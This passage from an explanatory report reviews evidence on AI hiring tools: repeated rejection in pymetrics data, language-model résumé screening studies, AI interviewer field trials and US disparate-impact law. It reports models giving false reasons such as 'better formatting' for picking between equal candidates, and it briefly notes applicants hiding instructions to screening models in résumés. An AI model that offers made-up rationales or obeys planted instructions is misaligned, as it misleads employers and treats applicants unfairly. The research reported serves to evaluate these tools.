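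The researchers also found that the same people were repeatedly rejected. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If each position had rejected 42% of its applicants, the average rate, and the decisions had been independent, only about 3% would have been rejected from all four. This comparison is rough because some positions rejected many more people than others, but the researchers still found more repeated rejection than chance would produce after accounting for those differences. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten.

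One reason is that pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for up to 330 days, so one poor performance on the games could count against an applicant for most of a year. In a few cases, different employers used the same model. Bommasani and colleagues contrast their findings with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies and found that repeated rejection was no more common than chance would predict. The two studies differ in other ways, since the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and counted calls from employers.

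In a simulation where people applied to jobs related to ones they had actually chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below one in 1,000. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

pymetrics agreed in advance that it could not edit or veto the research. Its current owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment from *Fortune*, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*.

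Selection rates alone do not show whether a hiring model predicts job performance. If a larger share of one group has learned a skill that the job requires, an accurate test of that skill will pass a larger share of that group. A lottery would normally give every group the same chance, but its scores would have no relation to performance. Yet Salem and colleagues cite a survey in which compliance with the four-fifths rule was the only specific claim that assessment vendors made in public.

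Repeated rejection is just as hard to interpret without performance data. Many employers may reject the same person because the games measure something that matters in most jobs, or because the games don't and employers using the same vendor repeat its mistake.

To find out whether the models underrated Black applicants, someone would have to compare the later performance of recruits who only just passed. If Black recruits with scores just above the cut-off did better than white recruits with the same scores, the models were underrating Black applicants. But this check also needs a fair performance measure. In the example where supervisors rate Group B 0.3 standard deviations too low, Group B's weakest successful applicants are 0.3 standard deviations better than Group A's, but supervisors rate the two the same, so the check would miss the bias.

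## Language models that screen applicants without outcome data

An employer that distrusts its own ratings and hiring decisions can use a general language model instead of training one on them. The model can score résumés even for a job the employer has never filled. The employer doesn't have to wait for ratings, and managers' prejudices don't enter the model through their past ratings and decisions. But the employer still needs performance records to find out whether the people with high scores are good at the job.

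### How the scoring works

The employer's software puts the job description, the résumé and some instructions into a single prompt. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which the model must score the match from 1 to 10. A 10 means the résumé matches the job description very closely in all key areas, a 5 means it meets some of the key requirements, and a 1 means there is little or no match. Developers have trained the model to follow instructions, and it writes its answer piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation of the text so far.

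Suppose the call centre's advertisement requires two years of customer service, and an applicant writes that she ran the front desk of a busy hotel. A keyword filter might reject her, while a language model will probably count the hotel job as customer service. But the model's score measures how well her application matches the advertisement. Even if customer service experience doesn't help people sell insurance, applicants who have it will score higher because the advertisement requires it.

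Commercial products work similarly. Castleman and colleagues describe LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, which compares a candidate's profile and résumé with qualifications the recruiter specifies, and a Greenhouse feature called "AI Screened", which scores applicants on required and "nice-to-have" qualifications. They say it is unclear whether the AI companies offer any guarantee of validity that outsiders can check.

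### Matching evidence to claims

Zhao and Wei set out what a developer would have to show for each kind of claim about a recruitment system. In simplified form, their scheme has six levels:

| Level | Evidence | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Extracted facts match the résumé | The software reads résumés accurately |
| Pair | Scores predict a stated label for an applicant and a job | The software predicts that label |
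| List | Independent judges check a shortlist drawn from the full pool | It finds and ranks relevant applicants |
| Case | Expert review, evidence of job-related validity, checks for differences between groups | It is fit for use in selecting people |
| Workflow | Logs of actions, errors, costs and human corrections | The whole process runs reliably |
| Outcome | Follow-up of hires, including performance and retention | The people hired did well |

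A developer also needs a sound comparison, such as random assignment, to claim that a tool improved hiring. The levels rank claims by how much depends on them, so a good study of pairs can be better science than a poor study of outcomes.

Instead of performance records, studies of language-model screening mostly use agreement with recruiters, overlap with past hires, or test cases with a known right answer. None of these measures can show how well the selected applicants would do the job.

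### Agreement with recruiters

In *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching*, Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings of 736 résumés from real job openings with human ratings. Zhao and Wei summarise the result as limited agreement that varied with the quality being rated. Better prompts raised some correlations, but the model's ratings were still not interchangeable with the recruiters'.

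Some developers claim more than their data support. *AI Hiring with LLMs* (2025) cites average scores of 7.68 from recruiters and 7.76 from a model as a sign of "high agreement". But if recruiters give Ana 9 and Ben 5, and the model gives Ana 5 and Ben 9, both sets of scores average 7 but rank the applicants in opposite order. The paper also reports correlations with the recruiters' scores, which are better evidence of agreement.

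But recruiters may be very poor judges when all they have is a résumé. In *Resumes for Selection*, Zhang, Roth and colleagues (2025) compared recruiters' ratings of résumés with later performance and turnover for 40 nurse applicants in the United States and 204 sales applicants in China. The validity estimates were around 0.04 to 0.07, and none was statistically significant. By Dunlap's formula, a recruiter with a validity of 0.07 would rank 52% of pairs of applicants correctly. Giving recruiters a structured way to rate résumés did not help.

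These samples are small. Even with 204 people, an estimate of 0.07 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.21. If the employers hired partly on the ratings, range restriction would also have lowered the estimates. But these results provide no evidence that recruiters' ratings are a good standard for testing a model.

A little mathematics shows how little agreement proves. Let a be the correlation between the model's scores and the recruiters' ratings, and b the validity of those ratings. The three correlations have to be consistent with one another, so the model's own validity must lie between

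ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a is 0.60 and b is 0.07, the model's validity could be anywhere from −0.76 to 0.84. Even if a were 0.90, the range would be −0.37 to 0.50. A model that disagrees with poor judges may therefore be better or worse than they are.

Some researchers test screening models against other models' judgements instead of recruiters'. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) compares a résumé screener with the combined judgement of three OpenAI GPT models, which it treats as correct. A screener could do well on this test by having the same biases as those models. Zhao and Wei warn of the same circularity when one family of models writes, filters and judges the examples.

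### Overlap with past hires

Vendors often use records of who got the job in place of data on job performance, because they have those records. micro1, which sells AI assessments of candidates, reports that its "AI Match Score" separates people who were hired from people who were not more clearly than a résumé score does, and that "hidden gems", people with weak résumés and high match scores, were more likely to be hired. Both results are about hiring, which is only a proxy for job performance. If the people making the hiring decisions had seen the match scores, the results would also partly reflect how far they followed the software's advice.

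In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, the recruitment software company Eightfold compared general language models with its own supervised learning model, so it had an interest in the result. Castleman and colleagues cite the paper as an example of measuring accuracy by overlap with past hires. A model that has learned from hiring decisions also has an advantage in predicting them.

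### Test cases with a known answer

Castleman and colleagues avoided human judgement by constructing pairs of résumés in which one candidate was better by design. They collected 186 job descriptions in 25 categories and had a language model list each job's required and preferred qualifications. A model then wrote a résumé that met all the required qualifications and no others. It made a weaker candidate by removing one, two or three required qualifications at random, and a stronger one by adding the same number of preferred qualifications. The stronger candidate therefore had all of the weaker one's qualifications plus additional ones.

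They also made pairs of equally qualified candidates by rewording a résumé without changing its qualifications and giving each version a name, award or membership that suggested the candidate's race and gender. A valid screener should choose the stronger candidate in an unequal pair and decline to choose between equals.

They tested nine models, all from 2025 or earlier. In each range below, the first number is for résumés written by Claude Sonnet 4 and the second is for those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column covers only software engineering jobs.

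| Model | Chose the stronger candidate: one qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 93–97% | 96–99% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 90–96% | 95–99% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% | 90% |
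| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% | 96% |

Llama 3.3 did no better on the hardest unequal pairs than the 50% expected from a coin toss, because it often chose neither. This also explains its high score on equal pairs.

The best models made fewer serious mistakes than the table suggests. Claude Sonnet 4 failed on about 4% of unequal pairs overall, but in 93% of those failures it declined to choose, so it picked the weaker candidate in only about 0.3% of pairs. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, picked the weaker candidate in nearly 20%. But an employer with ten jobs and 500 applicants can't leave every close call undecided, and Castleman and colleagues expect small differences to be common among applicants for competitive jobs.

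When the résumés of equally qualified applicants suggested race or gender, most models chose one of them more than 10% of the time. Some gave false reasons, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. When the researchers required the models to choose, they selected white men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

On real résumés, which the researchers took from a Reddit forum, the share of correct choices fell by nine percentage points on average, to 92% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 87% for GPT-5.

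Castleman and colleagues say that passing their test is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be valid. If a model doesn't rate a candidate higher for having everything another has plus a relevant licence, it shouldn't be used to screen applicants. But real applicants rarely differ by just one extra qualification. One may have sold insurance while another speaks Spanish, and the test has no right answer for that pair.

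The test also relies on the job description being correct. If the call centre requires five years of experience, a perfect score means that the model applies that requirement. Sackett and colleagues estimated the validity of years of experience for predicting job performance at only 0.07, so a model could get a perfect score and still do little to improve the company's staff.

### Newer tests

Larger and newer models did better in this study, so today's strongest models would probably get most of its pairs right. More recent studies have tested for other weaknesses.

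*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four language models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in fields including law, medicine and education. Fifteen experts checked the job descriptions and the intended order of the candidates. The models judged résumés in six ways, such as passing or failing them, giving them a numerical score, or choosing between two. Numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did. When a model compared two résumés, its choice depended significantly on which one came first. Names suggesting race, ethnicity or Indian caste made little or no difference. The models' stated reasons often didn't match their decisions, so reading only the explanation may mislead a recruiter.

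An employer can deal with the order problem by scoring each résumé separately or by running each comparison in both orders. Wording is harder to control. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 102 candidate profiles for 17 occupations and presented each in five ways, including with padding, in AI-polished prose, and with the kind of layout damage that file conversion causes. The most accurate of the six models they tested, Llama 3.1 8B, ranked 78% of pairs of unequal candidates correctly, but rewriting changed the result for 30% of pairs.

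Part of that 30% reflects small changes in judgment, because a fifth of the pairs were candidates of equal strength and any move between a tie and a narrow preference counted as a change. The models were also small, with two to eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and far weaker than those an employer could use today. So the study shows what to test for, but not how badly current leading models would do.

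### What one model looks for

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) measured how much weight a model gives to each part of an application. The researchers, who work for the freelancer marketplace Malt, built 10,800 profiles of software developers, covering every combination of features such as skills, experience, price and name. They paired each profile with 16 project descriptions, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored all 172,800 pairs out of 10 for how likely the freelancer was to be hired.

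The projects asked for at least five years of experience and offered €400 a day. Compared with an ideal candidate, scores changed as follows:

| Difference from the ideal candidate | Change in score |
|---|---|
| One year of experience | −2.25 |
| No track record on the platform | −1.2 |
| Distantly related technical skills | −0.7 |
| Prefers remote work when the job is on site | −0.5 |
| Daily rate above or below €400 | −0.3 to −0.6 |
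| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Female or Arabic name | Less than 0.01 |

A weighted sum of the features explained 90% of the variation in scores. In effect, the model used a formula much like one that regression might produce, but without any performance data to set the weights.

Some of the weights look sensible, such as a smaller penalty for closely related skills than for distant ones. The penalty for charging too little is more doubtful. One of the model's explanations was that a low rate "may indicate limited experience", although every profile stated the person's years of experience. A client who relied on these scores would miss some good candidates with low rates.

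Names hardly mattered on average, but they slightly changed how other features counted. For example, a weak reputation hurt people with Arabic names a little more. Demographic features mattered more when the model ranked candidates side by side, so the results of a fairness test on individual scores may not hold for rankings.

Hoffmann and colleagues propose comparing the model's weights with those of human recruiters, but comparing the weights with job performance would be more useful. A marketplace that keeps clients' reviews could check whether inexperienced freelancers really do worse, and by how much.

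### Models that favour their own writing

Applicants now use language models too, and an employer's model may favor people who use the same one. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common and had several models write a new opening summary for each. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one, without labels showing who wrote which, and chose the stronger.

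The researchers measured bias as the share of pairs in which a model chose its own text minus the share in which it chose the other text. After adjusting for features of the writing such as length, tone and vocabulary, they found a bias of 82 percentage points for GPT-4o, which means it would choose its own version 91% of the time. The larger models all showed a bias of at least 67 points.

Better writing might explain some of this, since no statistical adjustment fully captures quality. But GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 still tended to choose their own summaries when human judges thought the human-written version was better. The term "self-preference" may be too narrow, because much of the effect may be a preference for machine-written prose in general. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, and Llama 3.3 showed little preference for its own summaries over those of other models.

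In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their summaries with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own. The gap was widest in fields such as sales and accounting. Each simulated pool included the same five people twice, once with each kind of summary, so real gaps will depend on how many applicants use AI.

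Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the text cut the bias from 82 to 61 points for GPT-4o and from 79 to 30 for Llama 3.3. Adding two very small models and taking a majority vote cut GPT-4o's bias to 30. But if the two extra models voted at random, GPT-4o's version would still win about 70% of the time, a bias of 41 points. Most of the improvement could therefore come from adding random votes, which would also make the screener worse at finding good applicants.

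### Do the scores predict performance?

No published study appears to have compared a general language model's résumé scores with how the same applicants later performed. The closest is a dissertation by Couvillion (2025), *A Comparative Analysis of Predictive Model and Large Language Model Approaches*, which compared two ways of scoring workplace competencies for 103 employees taking part-time business degrees in China. Scores from a language model improved predictions of outcomes more than scores from a model trained on 636 other employees. The abstract gives no coefficient, and the participants already had jobs, so this is at most weak evidence that language models can detect something relevant to work.

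One argument for using these models anyway is that if recruiters' readings of résumés are nearly worthless, a model doesn't have to be very good to beat them. The quality of its reading also doesn't decline between the first application and the last. When Hoffmann and colleagues scored every combination three times, the score varied in only 2.5% of cases. A model can recognise relevant experience described in unusual words. A small firm with no useful records can also use one, and it doesn't copy the habits of that firm's past recruiters.

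These advantages have limits. A model that gives identical text the same score may still score the same facts differently if the wording changes. The job description can reintroduce the employer's habits, and the model's training text also contains prejudices. If many employers use the same few models, one model's mistake can lead many of them to reject the same applicant, as the pymetrics data suggested. Applicants can also hide instructions to the model in their résumés, and Zhao and Wei cite research in which this changed the results.

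The most basic limit may be the résumé itself, since even a better reader can't find information that isn't there. Zhang and colleagues found that résumés contain little information about how well people did their previous jobs.

The call centre has ratings for about 150 of its 2025 recruits and presumably still has their applications. A supervised model would need most of those records for fitting, but the company could use all 150 to test a language model. The model could score the old applications in an afternoon, and the company could then correlate the scores with the ratings. It should choose the prompt beforehand, because if it tried 20 and reported the best result, that result would again partly reflect luck. The estimate would be imprecise and, as in any study of people already hired, affected by noisy ratings and range restriction, but it would still be better evidence than agreement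 with recruiters.

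## Field studies that followed people after hiring

Suppose the call centre runs that test and finds that the language model's scores correlate at 0.15 with its recruits' ratings. By Dunlap's formula, the model would rank 55% of pairs correctly, only slightly better than chance. It could still help, because the company has to choose somebody and its recruiters may do worse. They have learned from the same late and incomplete outcomes as any algorithm. So the company should ask whether it gets better employees with the tool than without it.

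An employer could test a hiring tool by using it for a random half of vacancies and the usual process for the rest, then comparing the two groups of recruits after a year. It wouldn't need to know how rejected applicants would have performed, because it would be comparing the people hired through each process.

But the experiment would have to be large. Suppose the tool has a true validity of 0.30 and the recruiters 0.20, and each picks the top fifth of applicants. The tool's recruits would perform 0.14 standard deviations better on average. Noise in the ratings would shrink the measured gap to about 0.10, and the company would need about 1,500 recruits in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. A company that hires 200 people a year would take 15 years to reach that number. This may be why many field studies come from very large employers and use length of stay, which is in the payroll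 data for every employee.

### Formula against judgement

A recruiter often has a test score, an interview score and a résumé for each applicant, and forms an overall impression from them. The recruiter could instead combine the scores using a fixed rule, such as averaging the test and interview scores.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, compared two ways of combining information about applicants, by formula and by human judgement. Predictions based on judgement were consistently worse, even when made by experts who knew the job and the organisation. Formulas improved the prediction of job performance by more than 50%, according to the abstract reprinted by Decision Science News. An improvement of 50% would, for example, raise a validity coefficient from 0.28 to 0.42, and the share of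 pairs of people ranked correctly from 59% to 64%.

Formulas also tend to predict more accurately than human judgment in fields other than hiring. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues) reviewed studies of health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

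Formulas probably do better in large part because they are consistent. Suppose a recruiter weighs tests and interviews sensibly on average, but her weights shift with her mood and the last candidate she saw. Her judgements are then equal to a sensible formula plus random noise. If the formula has validity v and her judgements correlate with it at c, her own validity is c × v. With v at 0.42 and c at 0.67, hers is 0.28. A formula that copied her average weights would therefore choose better than she does, and an employer could build it without performance data, though it would also copy any prejudice she applied consistently.

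This research concerns information that someone has already collected. A person can still conduct the interview and assign the score that goes into the formula. A formula can't use a fact that it has no number for, such as an applicant's remark that she is moving abroad next month, so employers often let managers overrule test scores.

### Job tests in shops

*Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2008) was one of the first large field studies of job tests. Over a year, an American retail chain with 1,363 stores replaced informal screening with a job test. Because stores switched at different times, the researchers could compare changes in stores that had adopted the test with changes in stores that had not yet done so.

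The test raised the median length of stay by at least 10%. Autor and Scarborough found no measurable change in the chain's minority hiring, even though minority applicants scored lower on the test, and both minority and non-minority hires stayed longer. Their explanation is that the test and the informal screening were both unbiased. Managers had already been roughly accounting for the average difference the test measured, and the test helped them tell individual applicants apart.

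Autor and Scarborough describe the longer-staying recruits as more productive, but length of stay doesn't show whether they served customers any better.

### Managers who overrule the test

In 2018 the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li published a study of a job test at 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers. The test sorted applicants into green, yellow and red. Managers saw the colours but could hire a yellow applicant ahead of a green one.

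Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who overruled the test more frequently ended up with hires who left sooner. If they had overruled it because they knew something it missed, their hires should have been better. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports that the people these managers hired also had shorter tenures than those the algorithm would have selected. Employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed, but these managers sometimes went back and hired a green applicant they had passed over. Those applicants stayed longer than the yellow ones the managers had preferred.

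This result means that managers overruled the test too often, not that every exception was a mistake. It also depends on judging hires by how long they stay, and a salesperson who leaves early may have sold a lot.

### A résumé screener that people had trained

The economist Bo Cowgill went further in a 2020 working paper. He tested a machine-learning résumé screener in a randomised experiment on applicants for white-collar jobs, and he had data on how productive the recruits were. Applicants the algorithm rated highly were randomly assigned either to go straight to an interview or to have a human screener decide as usual.

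Candidates selected by the algorithm were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer, and 18% more likely to accept one. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. This is a large effect, bigger than the 0.14 in the call centre example, but it was measured at one employer and only among the people it hired.

The algorithm outperformed the same kind of recruiters whose decisions it had learned from. Cowgill attributes this to the recruiters' inconsistency. They usually turned down applicants without elite degrees or referrals but occasionally let one through. These exceptions were, in effect, accidental exploration, because the records showed how those people did. The gains came mainly from such candidates.

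### Teachers and police officers

Public employers keep unusually long records, and researchers have used them to study whether those employers could have hired better. A team led by Brian Jacob and Jonah Rockoff followed applicants for teaching jobs in Washington, DC, through written assessments, interviews and sample lessons. Undergraduate grades and performance in the sample lesson strongly predicted how effective teachers would be, but had little or no relation to who got hired. As in Shafiq's insurance study, outcomes were known only for people who were hired, so the relation between these measures and effectiveness could be different among all applicants.

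In 2016, Chalfin, Danieli and colleagues simulated using algorithms to help choose police recruits and decide which teachers should get tenure. For police, they used information available at hiring to predict which officers would later be involved in shootings or be accused of abuse. They estimated that replacing the riskiest tenth of recruits with average ones would have reduced police shootings by about 5%. For teachers, they predicted pupils' progress. Tenure decisions are an easier problem than hiring because the school has already watched the person teach.

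No police force or school used these predictions to hire anyone. The police measure is also contaminated by differences in assignments, because an officer on night patrol in a violent district is more likely to fire a gun than an equally careful colleague elsewhere.

### When an AI holds the interview

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports the largest trial of AI in hiring, which took place in call centres. The trial was run with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European companies. PSG received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025 and found 67,056 of them eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 applicants to an AI interviewer and 13,557 to a human one, and let the remaining 13,396 choose.

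The AI was a language model connected to speech software. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI, then followed the same guide as the human interviewers, which covered up to 14 topics such as commuting, career goals and past jobs. Applicants then took a test of English and reasoning. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to offer a job.

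The August 2025 version of the paper by Jabarian and Henkel gives the raw numbers, which work out as follows:

| Per 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 |
| Accepted it | 81 | 90 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed after one month | 46 | 54 |

The AI interviews raised job offers by 12%, job starts by 18%, and the number of people still employed after a month by 17% (18% in the 2026 version, according to Zhao and Wei). These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. In a survey of PSG's recruiters, 48% had predicted that retention would fall and 13% that it would rise.

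### Better information or an easier interview?

The extra starts in this trial can't be explained only by recruiters making more offers, although that usually brings in more starters even when recruiters choose no better. With human interviewers, 65 of every 100 offers led to a start. If the AI interviews had only persuaded recruiters to accept some weaker applicants, the ten extra offers per 1,000 applicants should have led to fewer than seven extra starts, but there were about ten. The AI interviews must also have changed which applicants got offers, or made people with offers more likely to turn up.

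Starting the job is a meaningful outcome here because recruits first had to pass the client company's checks and complete training. The difference between the two groups arose before that point. Among people who started, 82% in both groups were still employed after a month. The true difference could be about three percentage points either way, but there is no sign that the AI interviews picked people who were more likely to stay once they started. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, a summary from Jabarian's university, says that AI-screened people who accepted an offer and started were 6% more likely to stay, but that figure applies to everyone who accepted, including those who never started.

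Jabarian argues in Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025) that this 6% shows the AI "doing something better during the interview". Transcripts offer some support, since the AI covered ten or more topics in 50% of its interviews, compared with 25% for human interviewers. The 2026 paper's explanation is that many human interviewers vary in how they do the job, which adds noise to what recruiters learn about applicants. An AI that asks everyone much the same questions removes some of that noise. This explanation fits the evidence on formulas and the high estimates for structured interviews.

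But the economists Benzell and Fradkin point out in *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?* that the AI was also available at once, while applicants had to wait for a human interviewer. People looking for call centre work apply to several recruiters at the same time and may lose interest in a job while they wait. Faster interviews could therefore have raised the number of people who started work even if recruiters learned nothing more about applicants. However, applicants interviewed by the AI waited longer overall for a decision.

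The recruiters' task also differed, because for the human group they judged interviews they had conducted themselves, while for the AI group they judged interviews they knew an AI had conducted. They gave the AI-interviewed applicants higher interview scores, mostly by awarding a middle mark instead of a low one, but relied less on those scores and more on the English test when making offers. Relying more on a standardised test may by itself lead recruiters to choose better. PSG could separate these explanations by having recruiters judge interviews conducted by colleagues, and by making some applicants wait for the AI interview.

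The AI interviews led to more job offers despite some failures. About 5% of the interviews ended because the applicant would not talk to an AI, and 7% because the system broke down. Among applicants given the choice, 78% picked the AI, and they had lower test scores on average than those who picked a human.

### How much the productivity result shows

PSG judges its hiring by whether recruits start the job and stay for a month. Jabarian and Henkel's plan for *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* (2025), registered before the trial, listed no measure of how well people worked. The 2026 version of the paper adds one and reports no decline in the productivity of hired workers.

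Zhao and Wei report that only some of the hires had performance records. They used three performance measures, each covering a different set of workers and months. Within those sets, the differences between the two groups were neither statistically significant nor large enough to matter economically.

That is reassuring, but there could still be a real difference. About 3,400 people in the two groups started work. If all of them had performance scores, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.12 standard deviations. Only some of them had records, so the gap would have to be larger for the trial to have the same chance of detecting it. The people with records may also differ from the rest, for instance if weak recruits left before anyone recorded their performance. The three measures cover different people, so they can't be combined into one result for the same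 recruits.

In both groups, the employer had dismissed about 41% of the people who started and then left, mainly for absence or failed performance checks. Fradkin notes that the trial had little statistical power to detect a difference in dismissals, and Benzell adds that a measure like this could miss a few disastrous recruits.

Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG in August 2025, after the trial. PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis.

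The AI in the trial gathered information, but people still chose whom to hire, so the results can't show whether an AI that scored the interviews and rejected applicants would choose well. They also don't extend easily beyond entry-level service jobs. Jabarian thinks voice AI is currently best suited to structured roles with many applicants.

### AI interviews for software jobs

Aka and colleagues reported two experiments with AI interviews for mostly junior technical jobs in a paper first released in 2025 as "Better Together". Two of the researchers work at micro1, which built the AI interviewer. The interviewer asks about each skill a job requires, follows up on the answers, sets a short coding task and writes a report for the recruiter.

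For the first experiment, micro1 advertised four jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview. The 1,108 who completed it were randomly assigned to one of two groups of recruiters. Both groups saw the applicant's résumé and a score for how well it matched the job, and one group also saw the AI's report. Hiring managers then interviewed everyone the recruiters shortlisted, without knowing which recruiter had chosen them. They passed 46% of the candidates chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it, an estimated difference of 17.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 34).

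The second experiment tested the whole process on 34,493 applications for a junior engineering job. Some applicants had to take the AI interview before a recruiter looked at them, and only about 25% of those invited did so. Finalists from this group passed the manager's interview at a rate 20 percentage points higher than finalists from the usual process. The confidence interval runs from −3 to 43 percentage points, so chance could explain the gap.

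The report may help partly because it checks the skills people list on their résumés. In the second experiment, around 21% of those who completed the interview had listed a required skill that the AI rated "Not Familiar". An independent expert who scored 60 recorded interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements about whether a candidate had shown any proficiency in a skill.

The AI's report seems to add most for people with short records. In past data on 4,372 candidates, a model with only conventional information had a 62% chance of ranking a junior candidate who passed the final interview above one who failed. Adding the AI's report raised that chance to 79%. For more senior roles, the chance rose from 78% to 86%. Aka and colleagues therefore regard their experimental results as the upper end of what AI interviews can achieve.

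The study did not observe long-run job performance, including productivity and retention. Its outcome was whether candidates passed another interview, and people who interview well have an advantage in both interviews. The Marines' written entrance test predicted scores on another written test for a similar reason. Even structured interviews predict performance only moderately well, so a higher pass rate is a promising but limited sign of better job performance.

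The closest thing to a later outcome is whether candidates had reported a new job on LinkedIn after five months. Among people invited to the AI interview in the second experiment, 16% of those who skipped it had reported one, compared with 21% of those who took it and failed. Aka and colleagues suspect that people who complete the interview are searching harder for work. If so, some of the experiment's benefit came from filtering out less motivated applicants. The sample was too small to separate this effect from the value of the report.

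That filter takes up applicants' time. For every 1,000 people invited, about 250 spend 30 to 40 minutes each on the interview, or nearly 150 hours in total, and most get nothing for it. The filter may also hurt the employer. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with roughly 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs. According to Aka and colleagues' summary, requiring a recorded interview that an AI would assess cut the share who continued with their application by about 53%. The best-qualified applicants and women were the most likely to be put off. So even if a tool picks the best of the people who remain, the employer can end up with a weaker recruit than before.

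### The studies compared

No published trial of a language-model hiring tool appears to include performance records for a full year after hiring. The table also includes two studies from earlier sections, Shafiq's study of insurance agents and *Hiring as Exploration* by Li and colleagues.

| Study | Outcome | Follow-up after hiring | Who made the decision | Could researchers infer how rejected applicants would have done? |
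|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autor and Scarborough | Length of stay | Until people left or the data ended | Store managers, with a test | No |
| Hoffman, Kahn and Li | Length of stay | Until people left or the data ended | Managers, who could overrule a test | Slightly, from people hired after first being passed over |
| Cowgill | Interviews, offers, productivity | Some time in the job | Algorithm or recruiters for interviews, people for hiring | Partly, because some people whom recruiters would have rejected got interviews |
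| Jacob, Rockoff and colleagues | Teachers' effectiveness | Into the teaching job | Schools | No |
| Chalfin and colleagues | Police shootings and abuse, pupils' progress | Years for police | People, with the algorithm's choices simulated | No |
| Li and colleagues | Being hired, with ratings for a few | Varied | Recruiters, with the algorithms' choices simulated | Partly for interviews, by reweighting and comparing screeners |
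| Shafiq | Reaching a sales target | At least 122 days for those who had not reached it | Recruiters and managers | No |
| Jabarian and Henkel | Offers, starts, retention, productivity for some | One month for retention | Human recruiters | No, but random assignment allows a fair comparison of the two processes |
| Aka and colleagues | Passing a final interview, new job on LinkedIn | None for job performance | Recruiters and hiring managers | No |
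| Avery and colleagues | Continuing with an application | None for this outcome | Applicants | No |

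## What law and professional standards accept as proof

An American employer can start using a hiring tool without any evidence that it works. Federal law usually requires evidence only if the tool rejects one group at a markedly higher rate than another and someone challenges it. How much evidence is enough has been disputed for decades, and in 2026 the federal government began withdrawing its main guide to the subject.

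### The three-step test

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to a company that required a high school diploma or a pass on a general intelligence test. Both requirements shut out more Black applicants than white ones, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote this kind of claim into Title VII in 1991.

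A case that gets far enough has three steps, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's legal advisers:

1. The applicant shows that a particular hiring practice causes adverse impact, which lawyers call disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
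3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective practice with less adverse impact.

Suppose 300 people from Group A and 200 from Group B apply to the call centre. Its tool passes 120 people from Group A (40%) and 50 from Group B (25%). Group B's rate is 63% of Group A's, below the four-fifths (80%) that regulators use as a rule of thumb, and a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The call centre would probably have to justify the tool.

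If it then hired eight people from Group A and two from Group B, the ratio would be even lower, at 38%. But ten names drawn at random from the 500 would include two or fewer from Group B about one time in six, so the final hires alone would be weak evidence. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable for a test that screens out one group even if the final hires are balanced.

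### What the 1978 Guidelines ask for

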